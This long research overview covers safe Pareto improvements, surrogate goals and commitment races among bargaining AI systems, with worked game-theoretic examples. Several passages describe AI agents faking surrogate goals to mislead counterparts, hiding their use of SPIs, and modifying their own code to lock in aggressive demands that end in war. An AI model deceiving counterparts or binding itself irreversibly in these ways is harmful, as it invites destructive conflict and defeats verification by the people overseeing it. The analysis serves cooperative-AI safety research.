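The goods are worth 10. When armed bandits attack, the commotion destroys 2, the two sides split the remaining 8, and each spends 1 on food. If the caravan resists, all the goods are lost and people on both sides get hurt. Without weapons, there is less damage, and a caravan that resists keeps everything.

The bandits do better unarmed whatever the caravan does. But if they always come unarmed, the merchant does best by telling the caravan to resist, which gives him 9 and the bandits −1. The bandits got 3 before the SPI existed, and they may now prefer to give up banditry and farm, which is worth 1 to them.

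But both sides end up worse off when Kovařík replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers quit, the caravan can't travel safely, so the merchant stays at home and gets 0 while the rangers get 1. Both had 3 before anybody thought of the SPI.

Nobody gets shot in either of these outcomes, but violence returns if the two sides misjudge each other. Bandits who expect the merchant to order resistance to unarmed demands have a reason to keep their guns, since a caravan does better to give in when resisting would certainly bring violence. A merchant who thinks the bandits have already disarmed has a reason to order resistance. If both act on these beliefs, armed bandits meet a caravan under orders to resist, and people get shot.

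It can also happen when only some bandits use the SPI. Kovařík considered a merchant who has committed his caravan to respond the same way to armed and unarmed demands, but who can still choose the response. Resisting is better for him than giving in as long as more than half of the bandits are unarmed. If 80% are, his expected payoff is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 from resisting and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 from giving in. So the caravans resist, and one ambush in five ends in a real fight, where previously none did.

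This is the clearest case of a harmless substitute causing more violence, though the violence may not last. Armed bandits now get −2 each time and would do better to disarm or quit. In Kovařík's evolutionary version of the game, where successful strategies spread, the only stable result is that caravans resist and bandits leave. How bad this is depends on how much damage people do before then, which could be a lot if the weapons are more destructive than guns.

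This could happen without anyone planning it. Owners might keep the AI agents that bring in the most money and replace the rest, and the agents they keep might be the more aggressive ones. A counterpart might not be able to detect the change by inspecting an agent's instructions, because there may be no instruction to be more aggressive.

Oesterheld replied to Kovařík that he already knew about the problem, and that the conditions for avoiding it were less unrealistic than Kovařík suggested. His example was two people who each send a lawyer to settle a dispute. They sign a contract that pays the lawyers according to the altered payoffs, in which a harmless clash counts as a disaster. Either client can beg their lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer has a financial reason to ignore them. But Oesterheld acknowledged that a client who knows about the contract beforehand might hire a more aggressive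 lawyer.

Another reader thought the merchant could solve the problem with a stronger commitment. He should work out how often he would resist if all bandits were armed, and commit to resisting unarmed bandits just as often. Bandits should leave their weapons behind only for a merchant who has done this. Kovařík agreed that this would work but had no idea how to make such a commitment. Where unarmed demands are normal, a merchant may find it hard even to say what he would have done in a world without them, let alone prove it. Kovařík thought such a commitment was more realistic for very powerful AI systems.

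Kovařík guessed, with 75% confidence, that SPIs would turn out to resemble things people already do informally, with similar benefits and limits. A shouting match that never becomes a fistfight may be one example. Oesterheld replied that the claim was unclear, and that some readings of it seemed false, some lacked support and others were probably uncontroversial.

### When both sides can afford to demand more

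Demands can rise even when nobody makes a threat. Suppose an AI system has to divide 100 units with a counterpart that always accepts a demand for 50 but rejects a demand for 60 one time in five. Rejection leads to a war in which the system loses 100 units. Demanding 60 yields 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 units on average, so the system demands 50.

Now suppose that an SPI replaces the war with a milder contest worth 40 to the system. Demanding 60 is now worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, so the system demands 60. If one counterpart in ten doesn't use the SPI, and the system can't tell which, demanding 60 is still worth 53.2. War now breaks out in 2% of the system's disputes. The break-even formula can't describe this change because there were no wars before the SPI, and every multiple of zero is zero.

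How far demands rise depends on what the parties get when their demands are incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies renegotiation programs, which make their usual demands but look for a better alternative if those demands conflict. Under its method, each party gets at least what it would have got by fully conceding. For example, if system A demands 60 out of 100 and system B demands 80, conceding would give A 20 and B 40, so renegotiation gives A at least 20 and B at least 40.

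If B can count on this fallback, it has little reason to demand less. When A gives in, B gets 80, and when A doesn't, B still gets the 40 it would have got by accepting A's demand. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms offers the fallback unconditionally and therefore invites exploitation. He proposes that A offer it only if B doesn't bargain harder against users of SPIs than it otherwise would. He thinks this looks straightforward but still wants to check formally that it works.

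### Adopting the goal before making other commitments

The proof for the Demand Game compares the new instructions only with the default ones. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. A surrogate goal is better for the owner than doing nothing, but the proof doesn't explain why he shouldn't choose something better still, such as a surrogate goal combined with an order never to give in.

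Oesterheld's remedy, as DiGiovanni reports it, is to adopt the surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments. The sequence determines who makes those later decisions. If the owner decides before handing over control, he compares losing 10 with losing nothing and tells the agent to refuse everything. If he hands over control first, the agent, which has the surrogate goal, compares losing 10 with losing 50. It may still commit never to give in, but only if the owner would have made the same commitment against real threats. With this sequence, the surrogate goal improves on whatever the owner would have done without it.

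A business owner can hand over everything on one day, but this is harder for AI developers, because they make decisions that affect bargaining throughout training and may know from the start that a surrogate goal is coming. Oesterheld gave a similar example in his reply to Kovařík, in which he plans to let an AI with a surrogate goal manage his resources in 20 years. It would be a problem if that plan changed many of his other decisions in the meantime. DiGiovanni thinks that if surrogate goals do have to come first, getting the timing right becomes a priority.

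### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

DiGiovanni proposes two conditions a party could meet to reassure its counterparts. A party satisfies *participation independence* if its demands are the same as if its counterpart had not joined the SPI. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if its demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the counterpart would not join. He describes his formal definitions of both as provisional. He credits Baumann's threatener-neutrality and Kovařík's objection as inspirations for foreknowledge independence.

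An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would stay out. The AI system that divides 100 units does the same. It demands 60 from everyone because it expects most counterparts to join. If it had known that a particular counterpart wouldn't, it would have compared 28 with 50 and demanded 50.

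Participation independence gives the counterpart a reason to join, because the system demands 60 either way and joining can only make a clash less harmful. If the system demanded 60 from those who join and 50 from everyone else, many counterparts would have good reason to stay out. But participation independence doesn't reduce the 2% of disputes that now end in war. Foreknowledge independence prevents those wars by making the system demand 50 from everyone.

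The two conditions and threatener-neutrality therefore deal with different parts of the moral-hazard problem:

| | Threatener-neutrality | Participation independence | Foreknowledge independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener makes more threats | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it only if making a threat counts as a demand |
| The target refuses surrogate threats more often than default threats | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
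| The target refuses all threats more often because it expects most to be harmless | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it |
| Either side raises its demands after seeing the other join | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Either side raises its demands because it expects the other to join | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it |

(The table treats a refusal as a demand to keep what one has. DiGiovanni says that his own definition of demands isn't fully precise.)

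Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. DiGiovanni finds the case for participation independence simple, because a counterpart that joins is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. He says the exact argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers consider it important. One argument for it is that if a developer gives an AI system an SPI and keeps the system's demands where they would otherwise have been, the developer won't have caused extra conflict with systems that don't use SPIs. Foreknowledge independence seems the more important property for judging whether this research could backfire, because the danger comes largely from counterparts that don't join an SPI, while participation independence makes an SPI attractive to those that might.

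Foreknowledge independence is also hard to verify, and the system in the example has a reason to cheat because it would give up 3.2 units per dispute on average by demanding 50. Reading its final program would show whether its demand changes when the counterpart joins, but not what it would have demanded if it had held different beliefs when it chose the program. Participation independence is easier, at least when the parties choose their programs independently of each other, because the choice then can't respond to whether the other side has joined. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether counterparts could avoid checking such hypotheticals by verifying that an AI system has a surrogate goal and that its owner has fully delegated to it.

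Even foreknowledge independence may not answer Kovařík's objection if it covers only the AI system's choices. Suppose developers expect SPIs to be common and therefore release a system that always demands 60. The system satisfies foreknowledge independence, since no belief about its counterpart would change its demand. But its developers would have released one that demanded 50 if they had expected real wars. The condition also has to apply to the developers and anyone else who helped decide how aggressive the system would be.

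## Can an AI that adopts such a scheme be exploited?

Two parties can both refuse to join a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) even when both prefer it to their original strategies. A 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three obstacles: the other side may make higher demands, a party's choice to join or stay out may signal how aggressive it is, and the parties may insist on different SPIs.

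A small game from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* helps to show how these obstacles work. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting between them. A prefers slot 1, B prefers slot 2, and both would rather meet at slot 3 than not meet at all. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B picks slot 1 | B picks slot 2 | B picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
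| **A picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

B can accept slot 1, which is worth 1, or hold out for slot 2, which is worth 3 if A gives way and 0 if A doesn't. Holding out is better only if B thinks the chance of A giving way is more than a third. Suppose an SPI sends both assistants to slot 3 whenever they would otherwise miss each other. Holding out then earns B at least 1, so B should hold out if there is any chance that A will give way. If B would have accepted slot 1 without the SPI, A gets 1 instead of 3.

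A can guard against this by joining only if B's demands are the same as they would have been if A had stayed out (participation independence). But as DiGiovanni points out, that doesn't protect A if B stays out. B might learn that A is willing to join and conclude that A dreads a missed meeting. If this raises B's estimate of the chance that A will give way from 30% to 40%, B will stop accepting slot 1 and hold out for slot 2, with no SPI to reduce the harm if A holds out too. Staying out can have the opposite effect, because a party that turns down a harmless substitute for conflict may look confident of winning.

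The third obstacle is the *SPI selection problem*. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of two parties who would both rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight over it. One accepts only a lottery that matches the odds of winning the war, and the other accepts only equal odds. In the earlier territorial dispute, war is worth 40 and 20 to the two countries, a lottery at the odds of war is worth 60 and 40, and a lottery at equal odds is worth 50 to each. Each country would gain at least 10 from the lottery it likes less, but if each insists on the one it prefers, they go to war.

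Oesterheld and Conitzer, who identified this problem, informally suggested that a party could accept whatever SPI the other side demands. This prevents the war, but a country known to do this will always get the worse lottery.

### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that AI systems able to read each other's code can overcome these obstacles well enough to avoid the worst outcomes. In their model, each party submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. Neither party sees the other's program before submitting its own, so each chooses the program that seems best given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

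Wrong beliefs are enough to cause a clash. Suppose A and B each expect the other's assistant to insist on its favourite slot unless it faces a program that never gives way. The best reply to such an assistant is a program that never gives way, so A and B both submit one and both get 0.

The proposed remedy is *conditional set-valued renegotiation*. Each program has a list of outcomes it would accept instead of a clash. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the shared outcomes, and it never picks one that could be improved for one party without making the other worse off. If the lists don't overlap, the clash goes ahead. The parties therefore don't have to name the same SPI, as long as their lists have one outcome in common. They also have little reason to fight over the rule, because whichever rule they use, they can cut their lists down to the single outcome they would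 have reached under another.

When a clash would be worse for both parties than giving in, A should add to their list every outcome that gives B exactly what B would get by fully conceding, and gives A at least what A would get by fully conceding. B should do the same with the roles reversed. Fully conceding here means accepting the other person's favourite slot, which is worth 1.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
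|---|---|---|
| Outcomes A adds | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Outcomes B adds | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Outcome on both lists | 1 | 1 |

The parties can reach payoffs between those in the first table by choosing a slot at random. The only outcome on both lists is slot 3, so each gets 1 instead of 0. This point is called the *Pareto meet minimum*, where each party gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no party can do better without another doing worse. In a simple dispute over who gets what, the lowest such payoff is what a party gets by conceding everything.

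A's program should read B's program first and add slot 3 to its list only where the two would otherwise clash. Suppose A instead adds slot 3 against everybody. A then gets 1 against a B that would otherwise have clashed with it. But another B might have agreed to meet at slot 1 half the time and not meet otherwise, which is worth 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B. If slot 3 is also on both lists, the rule may pick it, and A gets only 1.

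The scheme limits what B can get to avoid rewarding aggression. If A offered to settle every clash by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, each would get 2 on average. B would get 2 by clashing with an A that never gives way and only 1 by conceding to it, so B would do better to provoke a clash. With slot 3 as the fallback, B gets 1 either way. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a joint procedure with the same minimum in 2013, but as Macé and colleagues note, he didn't prove that each party would choose to use it.

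Their proof starts from any program that A might have chosen and adds the extra outcomes to its list. If none of these is on B's list, nothing changes. If one is, the rule picks an outcome at least as good for A as before, because the proof requires a rule that never makes anyone worse off when the parties add outcomes that all of them like at least as much. A therefore can't lose by adding them unless B responds by bargaining harder. The same goes for B. If both parties add outcomes whenever doing so doesn't make them worse off, neither ends up with less than it would have got by fully conceding.

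This is a low minimum. A and B could have tossed a coin and got 2 each, but the proof guarantees them only 1 each. Letting them renegotiate many times doesn't necessarily help, even if every round must leave both better off. If each expects the other to offer almost everything in the last round, each will make only tiny offers until then, and they may finish barely above the minimum.

The guarantee also rules out only conflicts that are worse than surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, which the parties would avoid if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. But in the territorial dispute, surrender is worth nothing to either country, while war is worth 40 to one and 20 to the other, so the guarantee doesn't prevent that war. An AI system that would rather fight than give up everything could still start a very destructive conflict,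 particularly if most of the harm falls on others.

### What the guarantee depends on

The argument relies on three assumptions that real AI systems may not meet.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The parties choose their programs independently of each other | B can announce a high demand first in order to influence A's choice |
| A doesn't expect B to bargain harder because A offers a fallback | Offering the fallback may cost A more than it saves, so A may refuse |
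| Each party can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs | B can raise its demands because of the SPI and claim it would have made them anyway |

It also assumes that the parties know what each outcome is worth to the other. Macé and colleagues think it would be straightforward to relax this assumption by letting programs disclose private information under agreed conditions.

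DiGiovanni's unpublished work suggests that the core of the argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, though he still wants to check this precisely. In his 2026 model of AI bargaining, he drops that assumption and four others from the 2024 paper, including that AI systems have fixed abilities and commit to everything at once. He still considers the result important.

The assumption about beliefs has proved the most troublesome. Macé and colleagues called it mild, but Lukas Finnveden, who contributed to DiGiovanni's agenda, noticed that the algorithm with the unconditional fallback undermines it.

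Suppose A and B would both list the coin toss, which is worth 2 to each. B considers removing it and holding out for slot 2, which B thinks A would accept with probability 0.6. Without a fallback, holding out is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, so B keeps the coin toss. If A's program guarantees slot 3 whenever they fail to agree, holding out is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so B removes it. A then gets 1, whether it accepts slot 2 or falls back to slot 3, instead of the 2 it would have got without offering the fallback.

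Under DiGiovanni's proposed fix, A includes slot 3 only if B hasn't shortened its list because of the offer. If B removes the coin toss, it also loses slot 3, and holding out is again worth only 1.8.

Even if this repair works formally, it depends on B paying attention to the condition. DiGiovanni credits James Faville and Finnveden with the objection that parties may prefer to set their demands using crude information, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all. One possible reason is that a party that responds to every detail of another's program can be manipulated through those details. If B doesn't use SPIs and holds out against everyone who does, a clause in A's program won't deter it. A might then do better to hide that it uses SPIs, or not to use them.

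The repair also makes verification harder, because A has to know what B would have listed if A had offered no fallback. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games avoid some of these difficulties, because each driver can see whether the other followed the result. But neither can see whether the other wrote "dare" only because the token game had made a crash less likely.

### Faked and ignored surrogate goals

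An owner can cheat by giving his agent a fake surrogate goal. In the earlier example, the business owner still loses an average of 8 per threat with a real surrogate goal, because his agent gives up a market worth 10 four times out of five. If he could convince the rival that his agent dreaded burned money when it didn't, she would burn her money for nothing, at no loss to him.

The rival knows this too. The default threat, to run hostile advertisements, earns her 7.8 on average. If she thinks there is a probability *f* that the surrogate goal is fake and the agent will ignore her, a threat to burn money earns her at most 8 × (1 − *f*), even if carrying it out costs her nothing. The default threat therefore earns her more whenever *f* is above 2.5%.

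Making surrogate threats easier to carry out therefore can't compensate the rival for more than a 2.5% chance of deception. If the chance were higher, the agent would have to concede more often to surrogate threats than to default threats, which would make the owner easier to extort. DiGiovanni mentions interpretability tools, which help people work out what is happening inside an AI model, as a possible way to verify commitments, but they would have to be very reliable to satisfy this rival. Every fake she discovers will also make her less likely to trust honest owners.

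A rival who ignores the surrogate goal and keeps threatening advertisements leaves the owner no worse off, provided that his agent responds to default threats as it always did. But she might ignore it strategically, by committing to make only default threats unless the agent agrees to concede to every surrogate threat. The owner loses 18 on average from default threats and 10 from conceding to every surrogate threat, so he gains by agreeing. The rival now gets 10 per threat instead of 7.8. Nobody burns any money, but she has used the owner's fear of real harm to get better terms. This is the SPI selection problem again, since both sides prefer a surrogate goal to none but disagree about how often the agent should concede. The owner can resist by committing to the original terms, but if both sides commit, they are back to default threats.

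Exploitation doesn't require a threat. An agent that really has the surrogate goal treats $100 being burned as a loss of 50 units. If there is a 10% chance that the rival will burn the money for her own reasons, such as a publicity stunt, the agent should be willing to spend up to 5 units of the owner's resources to prevent it, even though the owner gains nothing. A rival who wanted to weaken the owner could keep creating such risks until the agent exhausted the owner's budget.

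The owner can avoid most of this waste by changing only how the agent responds to threats. But then the agent has to recognise threats, and a rival who doesn't state her demand may be hard to distinguish from somebody who just likes burning money.

### Never giving in

The owner could instead tell everybody that his agent will refuse every threat. If the rival believes this and hasn't already committed herself, she has no reason to threaten him, because she would lose 1 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. The owner then loses nothing, whereas he loses 8 with a surrogate goal.

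The policy leads to large losses for the owner when the threatener is committed too. Let *s* be the fraction of the original threats that rivals still make and carry out, because they bound themselves first, don't believe the owner, or haven't heard of his policy. He loses 50 from each of these threats.

| Policy | Owner's average loss per original threat | Part of that loss due to real harm |
|---|---|---|
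| Refuse 20% of default threats | 18 | 10 |
| Same, with a surrogate goal that deflects every threat | 8 | 0 |
| Same, with a surrogate goal that deflects 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Never give in | 50 × *s* | 50 × *s* |

Never giving in leaves the owner better off than a perfect surrogate goal only if *s* is below 16%, meaning the policy prevents more than 84% of threats. For someone who cares only about the real harm, the threshold is stricter. Never giving in leads to less real harm than a surrogate goal that deflects 90% of threats only if *s* is below 2%. These thresholds depend on the invented figures, but never giving in looks worse as the threatened harm grows, and surrogate goals are mainly for threats of extreme harm.

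In the earlier doomsday device example, system A's demand for an equal share is reasonable, but this doesn't help once system B has committed to demanding 80%. A could make an exception and back down if it verifies that B has already made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni explains that AI systems may decide against such exceptions, because a counterpart that sees the exception can exploit it by making high demands.

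A target can refuse to give in and still limit the damage by offering a fallback, as in the scheduling game. In Clifton's threat game, if the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The lowest payoffs in any efficient outcome are −5 for the target and 0 for the threatener. A target that refuses could therefore offer to destroy something of its own worth 5 if the threatener calls off the attack. The threatener would then get 0, the same as if it had never made the threat, and the target would lose 5 instead of 10.

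But a threatener now loses nothing when the target refuses, whereas it used to lose 2. Some threateners who were deterred by that loss may now make threats in case the target gives in. If the target always refuses, the offer leaves it worse off once the number of threats more than doubles.

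## Could work on commitments push AI systems to commit too early?

A policy of never giving in protects the business owner only if his rival hears of it before she commits to carrying out her threat, so each has a reason to commit quickly. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI systems could face this pressure in many kinds of dispute, and might commit before thinking about the consequences.

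Kokotajlo had in mind agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first among such agents largely controls what the others do.

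Whether an agent has committed first depends on whether it has already bound itself when it learns of the other's commitment, not on which commitment was made earlier. In a game of chicken, a driver who threw away the steering wheel an hour ago gains nothing if the other driver hasn't noticed. An agent that is still uncommitted when it learns that its counterpart will fight for 60% of some resource usually does best to accept 40%. It can avoid that position by committing before it checks what the other side has done, or even before it thinks hard about what the other side is likely to do. But then it also commits before learning things that would have helped it choose well.

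Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a little while and then alter themselves to resist and punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give it, which is the solution that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

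The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most that each could have used. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A demands 67 and B demands 50, and each treats the other's demand as bullying even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

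Kokotajlo called his claims strong, vague and weakly held, and he didn't predict that such disasters would be the default. He considered the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replied that an AI system could bind itself just by altering its code, that others would find its commitments easier to believe, and that some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked readers to imagine how that would have gone if she had been able to make any commitment she liked.

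### Two demands for 60%

The two AI systems in DiGiovanni's earlier example clash for a simpler reason: each locks in a demand for 60% of a resource before it can verify what the other has done. To see why both might do this, suppose the resource is worth 100, they split it equally if neither locks in a demand, and a war leaves each with 10.

| | B locks in 60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60** | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
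| **A waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

A gains 10 by locking in 60 if B waits, but loses 30 if B locks in 60 too. A should therefore lock in if it thinks B is less than 25% likely to do so before learning that A has. B may think the same about A, and then both lock in 60 and go to war.

Faster verification reduces clashes only if the systems don't speed up their commitments to match. If each system locks in its demand at a random moment within ten days, and verification takes a day, they clash when the two moments fall within a day of each other, which has a probability of 19%. If verification takes an hour, the probability falls to just under 1%. But if both systems also lock in their demands within the first hour, they are certain to clash.

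Each system could also make an exception and accept 40 if the other has already locked in 60. But DiGiovanni warns that a counterpart that sees the exception can exploit it by leaving out its own. If two systems that both include the exception split the resource equally, the choice of whether to include it has exactly the payoffs in the table, so the systems are still playing Chicken.

Another popular remedy is to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones just often enough to make them unprofitable. With the payoffs above, an agent that considers 50 fair could accept a demand for 60 slightly less than 80% of the time. Its counterpart would then expect slightly less than 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 from demanding 60. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni objects that this deters only counterparts who choose their demands in response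 to the policy. The agent does not let its policy depend on theirs, for fear of exploitation, and they may reason the same way. If a counterpart has committed to demanding 60 without considering the agent's policy, that policy leads to war at least a fifth of the time.

### How research could speed up the race

Someone who worries that research on commitments will backfire can point both to the tools it produces and to the ideas it spreads.

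Commitment tools can support both promises and threats. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) treats an inability to make credible promises as a major cause of conflict, but it also warns that commitment is often essential for making threats credible. A tool that can show that an AI system will honour a treaty could also show that it will never back down from demanding 60% of what is being divided.

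Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, makes the same point about threats but doubts that AI systems will easily understand one another's inner workings. Systems built by current methods may be as opaque as human brains, and even a thorough inspection could miss something that a system had secretly set up in its surroundings beforehand. She suggests that early AI systems might be bad at credible commitment despite being superhuman in other ways, and that their successors might redesign themselves to be more transparent. If so, research on verification could enable AI systems to make treaties sooner, but also to start racing to commit first sooner.

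Just learning about the race to commit first might do harm, since an agent that has never thought about it has no reason to hurry. But it doesn't always make an agent bolder. In the table, an agent that comes to believe its counterpart will probably lock in 60 should wait. If it thinks it can still commit early enough for the other side to find out in time, though, it has a reason to act sooner.

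Kokotajlo gives an example from his own life. When he first learned about *updatelessness*, which means following the plan one would have chosen before learning certain facts, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to that resolution, but an AI system that can modify itself might be able to.

Dafoe and colleagues hope that gains in coercive ability will mostly cancel out, as when two chess players both train and neither pulls ahead. They add that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because leaders who have them treat each other with more restraint. But nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing about the other's weapons before it acts. In the 60% example, the systems clash because each acts before it knows about the other's commitment, so the gains don't cancel out when both get better at making commitments. Dafoe and colleagues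 say that their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth.

They also ask whether multilateral commitment mechanisms, such as contracts that everyone has to sign, favour cooperation more than unilateral ones. The 60% example suggests they might, since A and B would never both sign a contract that gave each 60%. One-sided promises can work similarly if they take effect only when others make them too. Some US states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise, so a state that signs risks little if the rest refuse. An AI system could similarly commit to an equal split that becomes binding only when its counterpart commits to the same thing. Researchers who want to limit the harm could work on mechanisms like these before working on better ways for a single system to bind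 itself.

Leskelä considers having several AI systems jointly build an arbitrator, a far more powerful system that checks whether they mean what they promise. The arbitrator wouldn't need to punish anybody, but it might need an enormous advantage over the systems it checks, because people have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm and still mostly don't understand how they work. Building the arbitrator would therefore take a lot of resources, and the systems would build it only if they expected the resulting agreements to gain them more than they put in. Even a good arbitrator couldn't stop two systems from making binding commitments without it.

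### Would AI systems race anyway?

The most common reply is that keeping quiet about the race now would achieve little, because capable AI systems would discover it without help. Schelling wrote about binding oneself first long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and Kokotajlo traces discussion of the more general problem to at least 2009.

But AI systems may not also discover how to avoid the race. Kokotajlo argues that even a system clever enough to make credible commitments may make them hastily, because agents benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less. A system may therefore make its most important commitments before it understands the danger of haste. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether ordinary progress in AI will produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. In his experience, current models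 are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when he gives them plenty of background.

That experience supports both sides. An AI system could easily pick up the simple idea that committing first is an advantage but miss the subtler reasons to wait. In that case, research on those reasons would do more good than harm. But a system that reasons badly about SPIs might read the research and take away only the simple idea.

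In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni gives an example of how the simple idea of bargaining as a contest to move first can mislead. Suppose Alice has committed to join an SPI with Bob if Bob's program meets certain conditions. Someone might conclude that Bob should ignore the offer, since responding would mean moving second. DiGiovanni finds this unconvincing because ignoring the offer makes sense only if Bob expects to lose by responding to that particular information, and "moving second" doesn't explain why he would.

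Another reply is that the remedies for a commitment race need the same tools as the race itself. Two programs can each make cooperation conditional on the other's only if each can check the other, and most SPIs depend on commitments that the parties can verify. If researchers refused to work on verification, AI systems would find it harder both to lock in demands and to make peace. This is a good reason not to abandon the work altogether, but it doesn't justify every tool, since some help a single party bind itself more than they help two parties agree.

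### When waiting helps

An AI system can also protect itself without committing to everything now. In DiGiovanni's 2026 model of bargaining, Alice and Bob each eventually choose a program that decides what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. For instance, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. Alice and Bob start to bargain once each knows the other's program. Until then, they can commit to some constraints on their programs, open or close channels for learning about each other, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

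A partial commitment lets Alice bind herself on some points while she keeps thinking about the rest. DiGiovanni's examples include handing later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, and putting strong norms of impartial bargaining into a public document that governs how an AI system behaves. Some partial commitments are safer than others. If Alice promises never to accept less than 50%, she will clash with anyone who has locked in a demand for 60%. A surrogate goal doesn't fix any demand, so she can adopt one early without causing that clash.

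Closing a channel can also give a party more time. Suppose Alice plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will follow it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. If he can see that she has stopped listening, he has less reason to try. The danger is that Bob may stop listening too, so that each commits without hearing the other, as in the 60% example.

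Bob may get a worse deal if he waits to read Alice's program so that he can make a compatible demand. DiGiovanni points out that Alice can tell her program to demand more if Bob looks first. If he looked, he was probably planning to match his demand to hers, so she can expect him to accept less. Alice can do this even without a clever program, by watching the server where her program is registered, waiting for Bob to open it, and then locking in a high demand.

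Suppose Alice demands 70 if Bob looks and 50 if he doesn't. If he looks, he gets 30 for certain. If he commits to demanding 50 without looking, he gets 50 unless he is wrong about Alice, in which case they fight and he gets 10. Bob does better not to look if he thinks the chance of a fight is below 50%. If a fight would leave him with −100 instead of 10, that threshold falls to about 13%. The same problem arises if Bob commits blindly to a program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash, because Alice can demand more from programs of that kind.

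Waiting therefore helps most when Bob uses the time to think about bargaining in general or to develop better ways to commit, and when Alice can't exploit the delay. Waiting to see her demand is more dangerous if she can tell he is doing it. Renegotiation programs avoid this problem. If Alice demands more because Bob uses one, she no longer qualifies for the milder alternative to conflict.

Standard game theory would predict that Alice and Bob reach a Nash equilibrium. Unless they were choosing at random, they would then never both lock in 60, since each would have done better to accept 40. DiGiovanni argues that we can't rely on this prediction. Equilibrium requires each of them to be right about what the other will do, but if Bob finds out what Alice will do before he commits, he may end up in an equilibrium that is worse for him. This gives him a reason not to find out, and DiGiovanni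 knows of no standard argument for equilibrium that takes this into account.

DiGiovanni argues that Alice may not be able to predict Bob well enough from his past behavior without looking at his program, because Bob's earlier disputes may have had much lower stakes and Bob has probably changed his beliefs since then. She also can't safely assume that Bob reasons as she does, since there may be several groups of rational agents, with accurate predictions possible only within a group. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable or that it is rational to risk them, and he has some reservations about the phrase "commitment races" because of what people associate with it.

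If he is right, much depends on what AI systems believe about each other, and research could change those beliefs in either direction. In the 60% example, a system has a reason to lock in its demand if it learns that its counterparts nearly always back down, and a reason to hold off if it learns that they often commit blindly. So even an accurate description of the race could make some systems more likely to commit and others less likely.

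### Can a decision theory remove the need to race?

Some people think updateless agents don't need to race to commit. Such an agent can wait until a dispute comes, without binding itself in advance, and then do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. If giving in to a demand for 60% was a bad plan from the beginning, learning that Bob has made the demand won't change the agent's mind.

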